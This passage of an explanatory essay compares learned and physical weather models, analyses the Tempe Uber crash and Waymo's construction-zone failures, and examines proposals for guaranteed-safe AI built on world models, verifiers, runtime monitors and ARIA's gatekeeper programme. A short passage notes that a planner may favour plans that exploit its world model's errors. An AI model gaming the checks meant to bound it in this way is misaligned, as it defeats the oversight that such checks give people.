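| HRES (physical) | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora (learned) | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES missed the fewest records, but it forecast about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred. It therefore did best on a score that counts only actual records, but did worse than the learned models on longer forecasts under a score that also penalises false alarms. The second score weights a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, which may be wrong for a city deciding whether to open cooling centres. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that, after statistical recalibration,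 the learned models were more informative in most settings, including for records.

The choice of score may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the dilemma and also compared HRES with GraphCast when both forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

### Records and ensembles

Ensembles avoid much of this problem because they give probabilities instead of a single number. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physical one on heat over land in 2022. Depending on the forecast length, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble predicted, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, the better of the learned ensembles.

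Much of the physical ensemble's weakness seems to come from errors that are easy to correct. A standard statistical adjustment reduced its share of missed records to between 9% and 16%, but the adjusted ensemble predicted records too often. In forecasts made three days ahead, the ratio of observed records to the number implied by the forecast probabilities was 1.48 for the raw physical ensemble, 0.72 for the adjusted ensemble, and 0.97 for WeatherNext 2.

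The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the two learned ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the physical one did better on some scores. Weather stations provide a more independent check. In the station data, 50% to 52% of records exceeded every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physical one.

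These results are good evidence that learned ensembles can forecast heat records at least as well as the physical ensemble of 2022. They are weaker evidence about extrapolation, because a temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Seville, and a network could have learned from the weather there. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and they tested only one variable in one year.

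### Physical balances and small disturbances

A forecast can be accurate and still describe a physically impossible atmosphere. Cyclones with stronger winds generally have lower pressure at the centre, so one check is whether forecasts preserve this relationship. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated peak winds in 2025 but largely preserved it. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 and −0.84 in their forecasts, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's estimates of the actual weather. WeatherNext 2 learned the relationship even though its training scored each variable at each place separately, but the models might not preserve other relationships as well.

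Learned models respond less realistically than physical models to small disturbances. In a physical model, the smallest errors grow fastest, because they spread from cloud-sized features to larger ones. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, since each further improvement in the starting state extends the forecast by less. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that small and large disturbances grow at the same rate in learned models. If errors in such a model grew tenfold every five days, for example, each tenfold cut in the starting error would add five days to the forecast, without limit.

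They also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. Friction and mixing erase details of the past, so running physical equations backwards amplifies tiny errors until the calculation fails. Yet a network trained on ERA5 made useful backcasts up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead. It had evidently learned a smoother, more reversible system than the real atmosphere.

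Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that received only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. A network of the same design that received every variable at the shortest interval showed rapid error growth like the true system's, but its forecast errors were about seven times larger.

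The published versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacks the butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps shows something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Accumulated errors could explain part of the difference, since the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period.

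As with the orbit networks, the model that resembled the physics less closely predicted better on familiar cases. For next week's weather, the better predictions may justify failing to reproduce the butterfly effect. That failure matters more for forecasts several weeks ahead, whose probabilities depend on how disturbances grow, and for simulations of a changing climate.

### Keeping some of the equations

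A hybrid model keeps physical equations for the large-scale flow and learns the effects of smaller processes:

rate of change of the state = equations(state) + network(state)

In the earlier example, a hybrid model would use the equations to calculate how the wind cools the cell and a network to add the effect of clouds too small for the grid. The best-known hybrid is NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and others at Google described in *Nature* in 2024. They wrote the equation solver so that the network could be trained through it to make the combined forecast match ERA5. NeuralGCM's forecasts were competitive with those of the leading physical and learned models, and it could simulate decades of climate with much less computation than conventional models.

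Kochkov and colleagues reported that NeuralGCM did not extrapolate to substantially different climates. The laws of motion stay the same in a warmer world, but the network has no examples of how clouds behave there. Conventional parameterizations have a milder form of this weakness, since people tune them to the present climate. NeuralGCM also lacks the butterfly effect, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, so keeping some physical equations doesn't guarantee realistic error growth.

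Physical models can also supply training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to simulate plausible extremes that haven't yet happened, so that learned models have examples to learn from. The learned models would then inherit any errors in the simulated extremes.

### Models that fail differently

Forecasters don't have to choose one kind of model. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size, σ, and the correlation between those errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

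σ × √((1 + ρ)/2)

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the error by 2.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and by 13% if the correlation is 0.5. Alet and colleagues found that the errors of DeepMind's model were often less correlated with those of physical models than the physical models' errors were with one another. Adding DeepMind's model to weighted versions of the National Hurricane Center's multi-model averages reduced errors in a storm's path by 28% on average and errors in its strength by 6%. The existing average was better than DeepMind's model alone at forecasting strength at longer range, so the older models still contributed useful information.

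Agreement among several learned models is less reassuring, since Zhang and colleagues found that these models tend to make mistakes on the same records, possibly because they share training data. The center's operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP that individual models can also change their forecasts wildly from one run to the next, so specialists still have to judge which ones to trust for a given storm.

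People can rely on a learned model for ordinary weather even if they can't interpret its rules, because they check its forecasts against the outcome every day. Forecasts of weather beyond the historical record have no such track record, so people need another reason to trust them. Physical laws provide one, because they hold for storms of any strength. But a physical model also needs adequate parameterizations and an accurate starting state. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every member of ECMWF's physical ensemble had predicted 12 hours earlier.

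## Driverless cars: fixed object classes and learned driving

A driverless car has to work out the state of the road from its own sensors and act within a fraction of a second, whereas weather forecasters can compare several models before they issue a warning. Some engineers have given cars explicit lists of object types and rules for how each type moves, while others have trained a single network to do the whole task. Much of the public evidence about these designs comes from crashes and traffic incidents. The best documented is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

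### From sensors to steering

The classic design works in stages. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, describes how Uber's test cars did it:

1. Map: People first drove each route by hand while the sensors recorded its lane markings, kerbs, signs, traffic lights and buildings. The car later matched what it sensed to this map to find its position.
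2. Classification: The software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classed each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
3. Prediction: The software tracked each object's positions and predicted its path from them and from a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along the lane.
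4. Planning: The planner chose a speed and a course that avoided the predicted paths.

The map and the tracked objects are the state, and the prediction rules are part of the transition rule. People can read both the state and these rules, although in most such systems a trained network classifies the objects.

An end-to-end system replaces these stages with one network. In 2016 Nvidia trained a network to turn the image from a car's front camera into a steering command, using about 72 hours of human driving. Human drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to recover. The engineers added images from cameras mounted to the left and right, labelled with the steering that would bring the car back to the centre. The shortest taxi routes used to train other networks also contained few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

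A network trained to copy drivers can also mistake an effect of braking for a reason to brake. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine gave the example of a camera that can see a dashboard light which comes on when the driver brakes. A network could learn to brake when the light is on. This rule would match the recordings almost perfectly, but it would be useless once the network was driving, because the light comes on only when the car is already braking.

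### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 44 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The car's log shows how the software then classified her:

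| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
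| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking across the lanes the whole time, but whenever the software changed her class, it ignored her earlier positions. A single position gives no speed, so the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted a little longer, the software applied its goal for vehicles and bicycles and predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

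Both parts of the world model were therefore at fault. The state lacked her speed because the software ignored her earlier positions, and the transition rule had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the software could have predicted such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Keeping her earlier positions might have been enough to prevent the crash, even without a rule for jaywalkers.

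The delay left the car too little room to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly the braking could increase, so the car needed roughly 40 metres to stop. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact, so a correct prediction would still have come in time. When the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

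The software then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the software allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

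### The operator and the company

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. When police re-enacted the approach at night, an officer in the car could see a pedestrian at the edge of the road from 637 feet away. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

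The investigators also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had no safety division and had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between commands from the two. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Other factors the NTSB listed were the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's inadequate supervision of the testing.

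Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's training prepared them for it. People at the company knew that pedestrians jaywalk, but nobody had put that knowledge in the model. So the open-endedness of the world doesn't explain the missing goal, which was not an obscure exception like a potato in a car's exhaust pipe.

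### Finding the fault in the log

Because the software recorded its classes and predicted paths in readable terms, investigators could identify both the lost history and the missing goal. Uber could then fix both, so that the software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. The new software also no longer suppressed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This result is weak evidence about other omissions, since the engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

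If an end-to-end network had been driving, the log might have contained little more than sensor data and steering commands. Investigators would have had to search for the cause with probes and interventions, as researchers did with Othello-GPT. But even Uber's log shows only that the classification kept changing, not why. A readable model also helps only if somebody checks it. Anyone at Uber with access to the explicit rules could have noticed before the crash that they didn't assign pedestrians a goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, but the rules didn't prevent the crash.

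### Waymo's mixed design

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, now combines learned and explicit parts in its driving system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large network that the company calls a world model. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model based on Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do, draw a detailed map and propose a path for the car.

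Engineers can train the whole network together, as in an end-to-end system. Its parts exchange long lists of numbers that people can't easily interpret, but the network also outputs a readable description of objects, their properties and the layout of the road. A separate layer of software in the car checks each proposed path.

The predictions no longer have to come from a fixed goal for each object class. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes MotionLM, a 2023 Waymo network that treats a path as a sentence whose words are small movements. Like a language model, it predicts each movement from those before it. It can also predict several road users' paths together, so that one path can depend on another. If its training data include people crossing the road between junctions, such a network can learn to predict these crossings without anyone writing a rule. But people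 cannot check whether it has learned this by reading a list of goals. As with a learned weather model, they can read much of the state but not the rule that predicts the next state.

Waymo presents the separate checks as its main advantage over end-to-end competitors. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car, unlike a chatbot user, can't start again after a mistake. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is a sensible reason to want a second system. In a blog post published the same day, Waymo (2026) adds that the AI is only as effective as the governance that evaluates it, as the Tempe crash also showed.

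The checks depend on the state they receive. If a lane is closed but empty, and the car's representation of the road omits the closure, a path through the lane will pass any collision test. Waymo gives a similar example of what the vision-language model adds, in which a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lanes around it are clear, but the car should still turn round or take another route.

### Practising in a learned simulator

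Waymo trains and tests its driving software in a learned simulator, where other road users can respond to what the software does. Cars in a replay of recorded traffic can't react, so if the software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind will drive straight through its car. The simulator starts from a compact description of the scene and generates matching camera images and lidar readings. Engineers can use text to change the weather or the time of day.

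Another network, the critic, rates the driving. Reinforcement learning uses these ratings as rewards and penalties, which makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Wayve, a British company that favours end-to-end driving, has also built learned simulators. One of these, GAIA-1 (2023), generates driving video from earlier frames, text and the car's actions.

A simulator lets engineers test dangerous situations safely, but it can share the driving software's blind spots. Waymo derives the driver, the simulator and the critic from the same underlying model. If that model represents a rare situation badly, the simulator may never generate it realistically, and the critic may not penalise the driver's wrong response. Learned weather models may share mistakes for a similar reason.

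Real driving provides a more independent check. The critic searches Waymo's driving logs for poor behaviour, and the company generates better responses, trains on them and tests the result in the simulator. This can correct errors that the simulator did not reveal, but only after a car has made them on a real road and the critic has detected them.

### Fewer crashes, but recurring errors in closed lanes

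Waymo's safety record is very good on average. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,025.

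An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), also found a large advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles. The advantage may vary by city, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. The US has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three in 270 million miles at that rate.

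Waymo's cars had a recurring problem with road closures that these averages didn't show. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars for a software fix after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past ramp closure signs.

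The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept driving on city streets.

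The department noted that the cars had entered the closure despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to freeways. Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. It was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

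Driverless cars can have a low crash rate and still endanger road workers, because most miles don't include a closed lane and a car can enter one many times before it hits anybody. A closure is also a clear case of distribution shift, because it changes which parts of a familiar road a car may use. The public accounts don't show whether the cars failed to detect the closure or detected it and planned badly. Waymo's readable representations may help its engineers find out, but outsiders have nothing like the second-by-second log from Tempe.

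### What a comparison with Tesla and Wayve can show

Wayve trains a single network for the entire driving task and argues that this approach adapts more easily to new cities and conditions. Tesla has been moving in the same direction, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla and Waymo differ in degree, since Waymo also trains its network as a whole. Tesla's cars have a screen that shows the vehicles and pedestrians they detect, but this doesn't establish that the steering depends on those objects, just as a successful probe doesn't establish that a network uses the information the probe finds.

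Regulators' records don't show which approach is safer. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, while the company's Full Self-Driving software was in use. The reports are good evidence that the software made serious errors, but they don't give a rate per mile. The software also required a human driver to supervise it and intervene, so drivers kept some errors from becoming crashes, and driver inattention may have contributed to some crashes, as in Tempe.

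California's records don't provide a matching figure for driverless cars either. According to a California State Assembly paper, Waymo was the only autonomous-vehicle company with a deployment permit, so Tesla and Wayve had no comparable commercial miles in the state.

Even with better records, crash rates alone wouldn't show how much the world model affects safety. Waymo uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Their cars also drive in different places, at different speeds and under different rules about when a person must take over. Waymo chooses where its cars operate and can withdraw them from freeways within days, which lowers its risk whatever model the cars use. A fair test would compare two systems with the same sensors, roads and operating rules that differ only in whether they plan from explicit objects.

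## Safety proofs that rest on an explicit world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in AI systems that could do great harm. In their example, a driverless car that covers a million miles without a serious failure probably has a low failure rate on similar roads, but that record becomes a poor guide if conditions change, perhaps because human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. The paper calls for developers to supply a proof of safety, or at least a calculated limit on the probability of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already called proof the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence.

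A proof about what an AI system will do in the world has to start from a model of the world. Critics therefore object that the approach only moves the problem of reliability from the system to the model.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- The world model predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output.
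- The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification in the model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Proving that a DNA synthesis machine rejects every sequence on a fixed list does not require a model of disease, because the rule concerns only the machine's inputs and outputs. But a proof that nothing it makes will harm anyone would require a model of what DNA does in the body.

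The verifier can check an AI system's actions without anyone having to understand the system itself. A trained network could propose each action, and the verifier would block any that it couldn't prove safe in the world model. This partly answers Zac Hatfield-Dodds's objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a network with a few billion weights is far too big for verification tools, because a single action is usually much easier to analyse than the network that chose it. The world model can also be simpler than the AI system, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

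The specification can be wrong too. Nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice from a chatbot, and a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it.

### Grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide if developers could build them:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design. |
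| 1 | A learned simulator that people can't read. |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models. People test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed. |
| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly machine-written, that human experts have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics. |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

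Level 5 suits only requirements that can be proved whatever the world is like, such as a program never outputting more than 100 characters.

Language models could write world models as code, and these models might reach Level 2, 3 or 4 depending on how thoroughly people check them. Tests alone can miss errors, as with the generated game programs that passed every test but lacked a rule. Causal models learned from data also rest on assumptions that need checking.

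At Level 4, a "sound" simplification must allow everything that physics allows, though it may also allow things that can't happen. A safety model that omits a possible event can make a dangerous plan look safe. Soundness means the reverse for a chess network, which can leave out legal moves and still be sound.

Dalrymple and colleagues call Level 4 very ambitious because of the computation it would take. They also accept that physics alone isn't enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation.

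### How model error enters the guarantee

A short calculation shows how much the guarantee depends on the model. Suppose that the probability of harm over T steps is at most ε in the model. Suppose also that, from any state the system reaches, the model and the world differ by at most δ in the probability they assign to any event in the next step (their total variation distance).

We can then imagine the model and the world running side by side from the same state, with their random events matched as closely as possible. At each step, they reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance that they separate at some point in T steps is therefore at most

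1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ ≤ Tδ

As long as they stay together, harm occurs in the world only if it also occurs in the model. Adding the two probabilities gives

P(harm in the world) ≤ ε + Tδ

Let ε be one in a million, δ be 0.00001 and T be 1,000. The bound is then 0.000001 + 0.01, or 1.0001%, and nearly all of it comes from model error. A perfect proof, with ε = 0, would only reduce it to 1%. These are the bounds for smaller model errors:

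| Model error per step (δ) | Bound on harm over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.0001% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1001% |
| 0.000000001 | 0.0002% |

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for a system that is certain to be safe in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, the system stays safe in the real world over T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵀ, which is 99.005% in this example.

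The bound is an upper limit, and the true risk can be much lower because most modelling errors do no harm. But if each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an event that the model omits and that always causes harm, the true risk is about 0.995%, almost as high as the bound.

Someone also has to estimate δ. If a model predicts a single next state, people can count how often it is wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below δ, they need about 3/δ steps without a mistake, which is 300,000 steps for the first row of the table and three billion for the last.

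Even then, the result applies only to situations like those observed. As with the game programs, a planner may favour plans that exploit the model's errors, so the model's error rate could be much higher on the chosen plans than in ordinary operation.

### Proofs about programs and models of open systems

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. Brian Cantwell Smith used this case in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to argue that a proof of correctness covers less than people tend to assume. The proof relates a program to its specification, but both are formal descriptions, and the proof doesn't cover how they relate to the world. The system's designers hadn't anticipated radar echoes from the moon, so proving that the software met its specification wouldn't have prevented the false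 alarm.

Cantwell Smith thought this problem affects every program that acts in the world. A model has to leave things out to be useful, but the program's actions also affect the things the model leaves out.

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made a related argument about scientific models in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). They use "verify" to mean establishing that a model is true, which engineers would treat as model validation. They argue that this is possible only in closed systems such as logic and mathematics, because models of natural systems depend on conditions nobody fully knows. Different models can also produce the same results, as gravity and a spring-like force do for a circular orbit, and two errors in one model can cancel out. Successful predictions therefore support a model without proving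 it.

These arguments rule out certainty about the physical world, but people rarely need certainty. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. Better engineering theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Bridges are open systems too, and their designers never had a complete model of wind, rust and traffic. This history supports using explicit models, but it doesn't show that proofs are necessary, since engineers rely on estimates and safety margins.

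### What critics of safety proofs object to

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults. The proof didn't cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. If those figures are right, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

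Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. He argues that to predict how a new virus would affect people, a verifier would have to simulate a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, researchers could simulate one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

A commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than Dalrymple and colleagues made, since they also suggest DNA machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. That narrower proof seems feasible, but it doesn't cover dangerous sequences that nobody has listed. Elsewhere, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a limit on the risk from any given sequence, so Dickson's criticism applies to part of their plan.

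In another reply to Dickson, Steve Omohundro argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena and that engineers have good formal models based on it. He may well be right that fundamental physics isn't the main obstacle. But with complete laws, we would still need to know the current state of a particular body or city, and calculating from the laws at that scale is far too slow.

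Omohundro also argued that people don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems to be easy to verify. This answers some theoretical objections well. For example, Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently, but engineers can avoid the difficult cases. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) finds that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible, but it uses very strict definitions, such as counting a system as "safe" only if it never makes a false claim.

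Good design helps less with harm outside the system. A commenter gave the example of a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every server the program might contact.

### Conservative models, monitors and visible assumptions

Proponents don't claim that every model will be accurate. Their first reply is that a model can be conservative, allowing a set of possible events without giving each one a probability. Suppose the robot on the line of five positions must never reach position 5, where there is a drop. Its wheels sometimes slip, so the model allows each move to the right either to succeed or to leave the robot where it is. After three such moves from position 1, the robot could be anywhere from 1 to 4, so a program that then stops is safe however often the wheels slip.

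In the bound, δ is now the chance per step that the world does something outside the allowed set. This chance can be far smaller than the error in a precise prediction. But the proof no longer applies if the floor is so icy that the robot can slide two positions at once.

Conservative models also make it harder to prove that a system will do anything useful. In the slippery-wheel model, for example, nobody can prove that the robot will reach a charger at position 4. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour conservatively, because an accurate and readable model of a person may be impossible. A model in which pedestrians could walk in any direction would have included the crossing that Uber's rules omitted in Tempe. But a car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did might have to crawl past every crowded pavement.

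The second reply is runtime monitoring. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two differ. If it catches 90% of the departures from the model in time, and the backup never causes harm, the bound in the earlier example falls from about 1% to about 0.1%. However, the monitor can detect departures only in the quantities it measures, and some departures leave no time to react. The backup may also be hard to build, since a car on a motorway, for example, can't simply switch off.

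Dalrymple and colleagues also propose approving a system for a limited period. Cutting T from 1,000 to 100 reduces the model-error term tenfold, but the errors over ten such periods add up to the original total unless people correct the model between periods using what they have learned.

Their most general reply is that any method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model lets regulators and outsiders inspect those assumptions. This is an advantage over a test score, but only if somebody actually inspects them, and nobody did this effectively at Uber.

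Another argument for this approach is that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, world models accurate enough for safety proofs must be possible. This is less convincing, because the model inside such a system might be unreadable, and an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover every harmful plan.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, began its Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which would check its outputs against a model and a specification.

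In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million it had set aside for the specialised systems to mathematical modelling and verification tools.

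It later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and shifted the emphasis to making society more resilient. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. The programme ends in 2027.

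ARIA attributed these changes to the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cyberattacks and the open release of powerful models, which people can use without any gatekeeper. It did not cite the difficulty of modelling physical systems, and it still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. However, the programme will now produce less evidence about physical systems than ARIA had planned. One early project interviewed more than 80 professionals while building mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, which suggests that such models can require a lot of human work.

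Ammann accepts that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, the reliability problem shifts to the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

### Mathematics and software

A proof in pure mathematics doesn't depend on a model of the physical world that could be wrong. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long, and six checkers have accepted it. People can trust such a proof without reading it because they can rely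 on the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code.

People do have to read the theorem, because the checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement is the one they meant. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. Fortunately, the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

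Software is close to mathematics because a program is a formal object. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

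Developers had previously tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running small test programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing can't try every input, because there are about 10²⁴ possible inputs just ten bytes long, and a computer trying a million a second would need 38 billion years to get through them. For 239 of the test programs, the proofs establish that the program exits normally on every input below 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

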